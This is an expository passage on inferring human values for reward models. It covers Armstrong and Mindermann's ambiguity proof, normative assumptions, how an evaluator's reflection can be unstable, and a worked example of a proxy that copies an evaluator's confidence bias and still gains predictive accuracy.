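Suppose the edits show that a proxy rewards length, and new comparisons confirm that the evaluator prefers longer answers. The developer still doesn't know whether the evaluator values length or makes a consistent mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to answer such questions. They divide an explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which represents how the person turns those values into choices, including all biases. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the behaviour.

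For an evaluator who always picks the longer of two answers, all of these explanations fit:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | She mistakes length for correctness |
| Long answers | She picks the answer she values more |
| Short answers | She picks the answer she values less |
| Nothing about the answers | She picks the longer one from habit |

Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour. New cases don't help here the way they did with rival weightings. If she picks a short answer tomorrow, we can make each explanation fit that choice by changing its planner.

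Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits also generates the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
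2. Some absurd explanations need only a few lines more than the behaviour. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and has her maximise it. Another says that she values nothing and acts this way regardless.
3. Reversing a reasonable explanation adds almost nothing to its length. A minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner give a person who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it.

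Favoring simplicity therefore can't rule out the absurd explanations or distinguish a reward function from its negative. This holds in any programming language that can briefly express the few operations involved. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the proof of the ambiguity doesn't depend on it.

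People routinely distinguish values from mistakes, and often agree about them. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes and a focus on the liberal arts, and we don't consider that the student might have chosen Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that people don't learn these from the behaviour they are explaining. A developer can also make such assumptions, for instance that people seldom choose the opposite of what they want. The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues relies on them too, because its candidate reasons are mainly ones that are plausible according to a language model.

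Another reply is to ask the evaluator to reflect. She may see that she has been choosing long wrong answers and call this a mistake. But her statement is more behaviour, and treating it as a correction assumes that it is a better guide to her values than her earlier choices were. Reflection can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people changed their views about which choices between gambles were rational after hearing an argument, and other research in which answers depended on the order of the questions. A developer should therefore vary the order and present arguments on both sides. If her verdict changes each time, she may not have a settled view for the proxy to capture.

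Other evidence can make one explanation much more plausible than another. Suppose the evaluator prefers long wrong answers to short correct ones only when she can't check the facts, and switches once she has an answer key. She probably values correctness and used length as a substitute for it. This conclusion still assumes that people choose closer to their values when they know more, which few would dispute here. The proof shows that every inference about values requires assumptions, but some assumptions can be much better than others. Developers should state their assumptions so that the evaluator and others can object.

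### Why copying a bias improves accuracy

Suppose an evaluator's ratings depend on correctness $C$ and on how confident an answer sounds, $T$. The two cues are standardised and independent, and

$$J=0.8C+0.4T+e,$$

where the noise has a variance of 0.20. When she sees this formula, she says that a confident tone shouldn't count. The table compares a proxy that copies her ratings with one that follows the standard she endorses, using the arccosine formula for pairs.

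| Proxy | Agreement with her choices | Agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8C+0.4T$ | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| $C$ | 79.5% | 100% |

Removing the bias lowers predictive accuracy by almost six points, so a developer who selects proxies by accuracy would keep the bias. Repeated ratings wouldn't reveal it either. If she had said that a confident tone makes an answer more useful, the first proxy would be the faithful one, even though none of the predictions would have changed. The same problem can arise when a developer uses predictive accuracy to decide how much influence people's corrections should have. If people sincerely disown a habit but keep following it, their corrections will make the predictions worse and so have little influence.

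Once the evaluator has rejected a cue, the developer should keep it in the model during the fit and set its weight to zero afterwards. Suppose her ratings give weights of 0.6 to correctness, 0.4 to clarity and 0.4 to a confident tone, and that tone correlates at 0.5 with clarity but not with correctness. If the developer leaves tone out of the fit, the weight on clarity rises to $0.4+0.5\times0.4=0.6$. Clarity then seems as important as correctness because its weight includes part of the effect of tone.

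A neural reward model has no single weight to set to zero, so developers may change the training data instead, as Movva and colleagues did with the refusals. The researchers reversed the labels because they considered the preferred answers unsafe, but the people who voted against refusals may have really preferred those answers, and nobody asked them whether they agreed with the change. The correction may well be right, but the resulting reward model follows the researchers' standard on those questions, so a developer who uses it should no longer describe it as a model of the voters.
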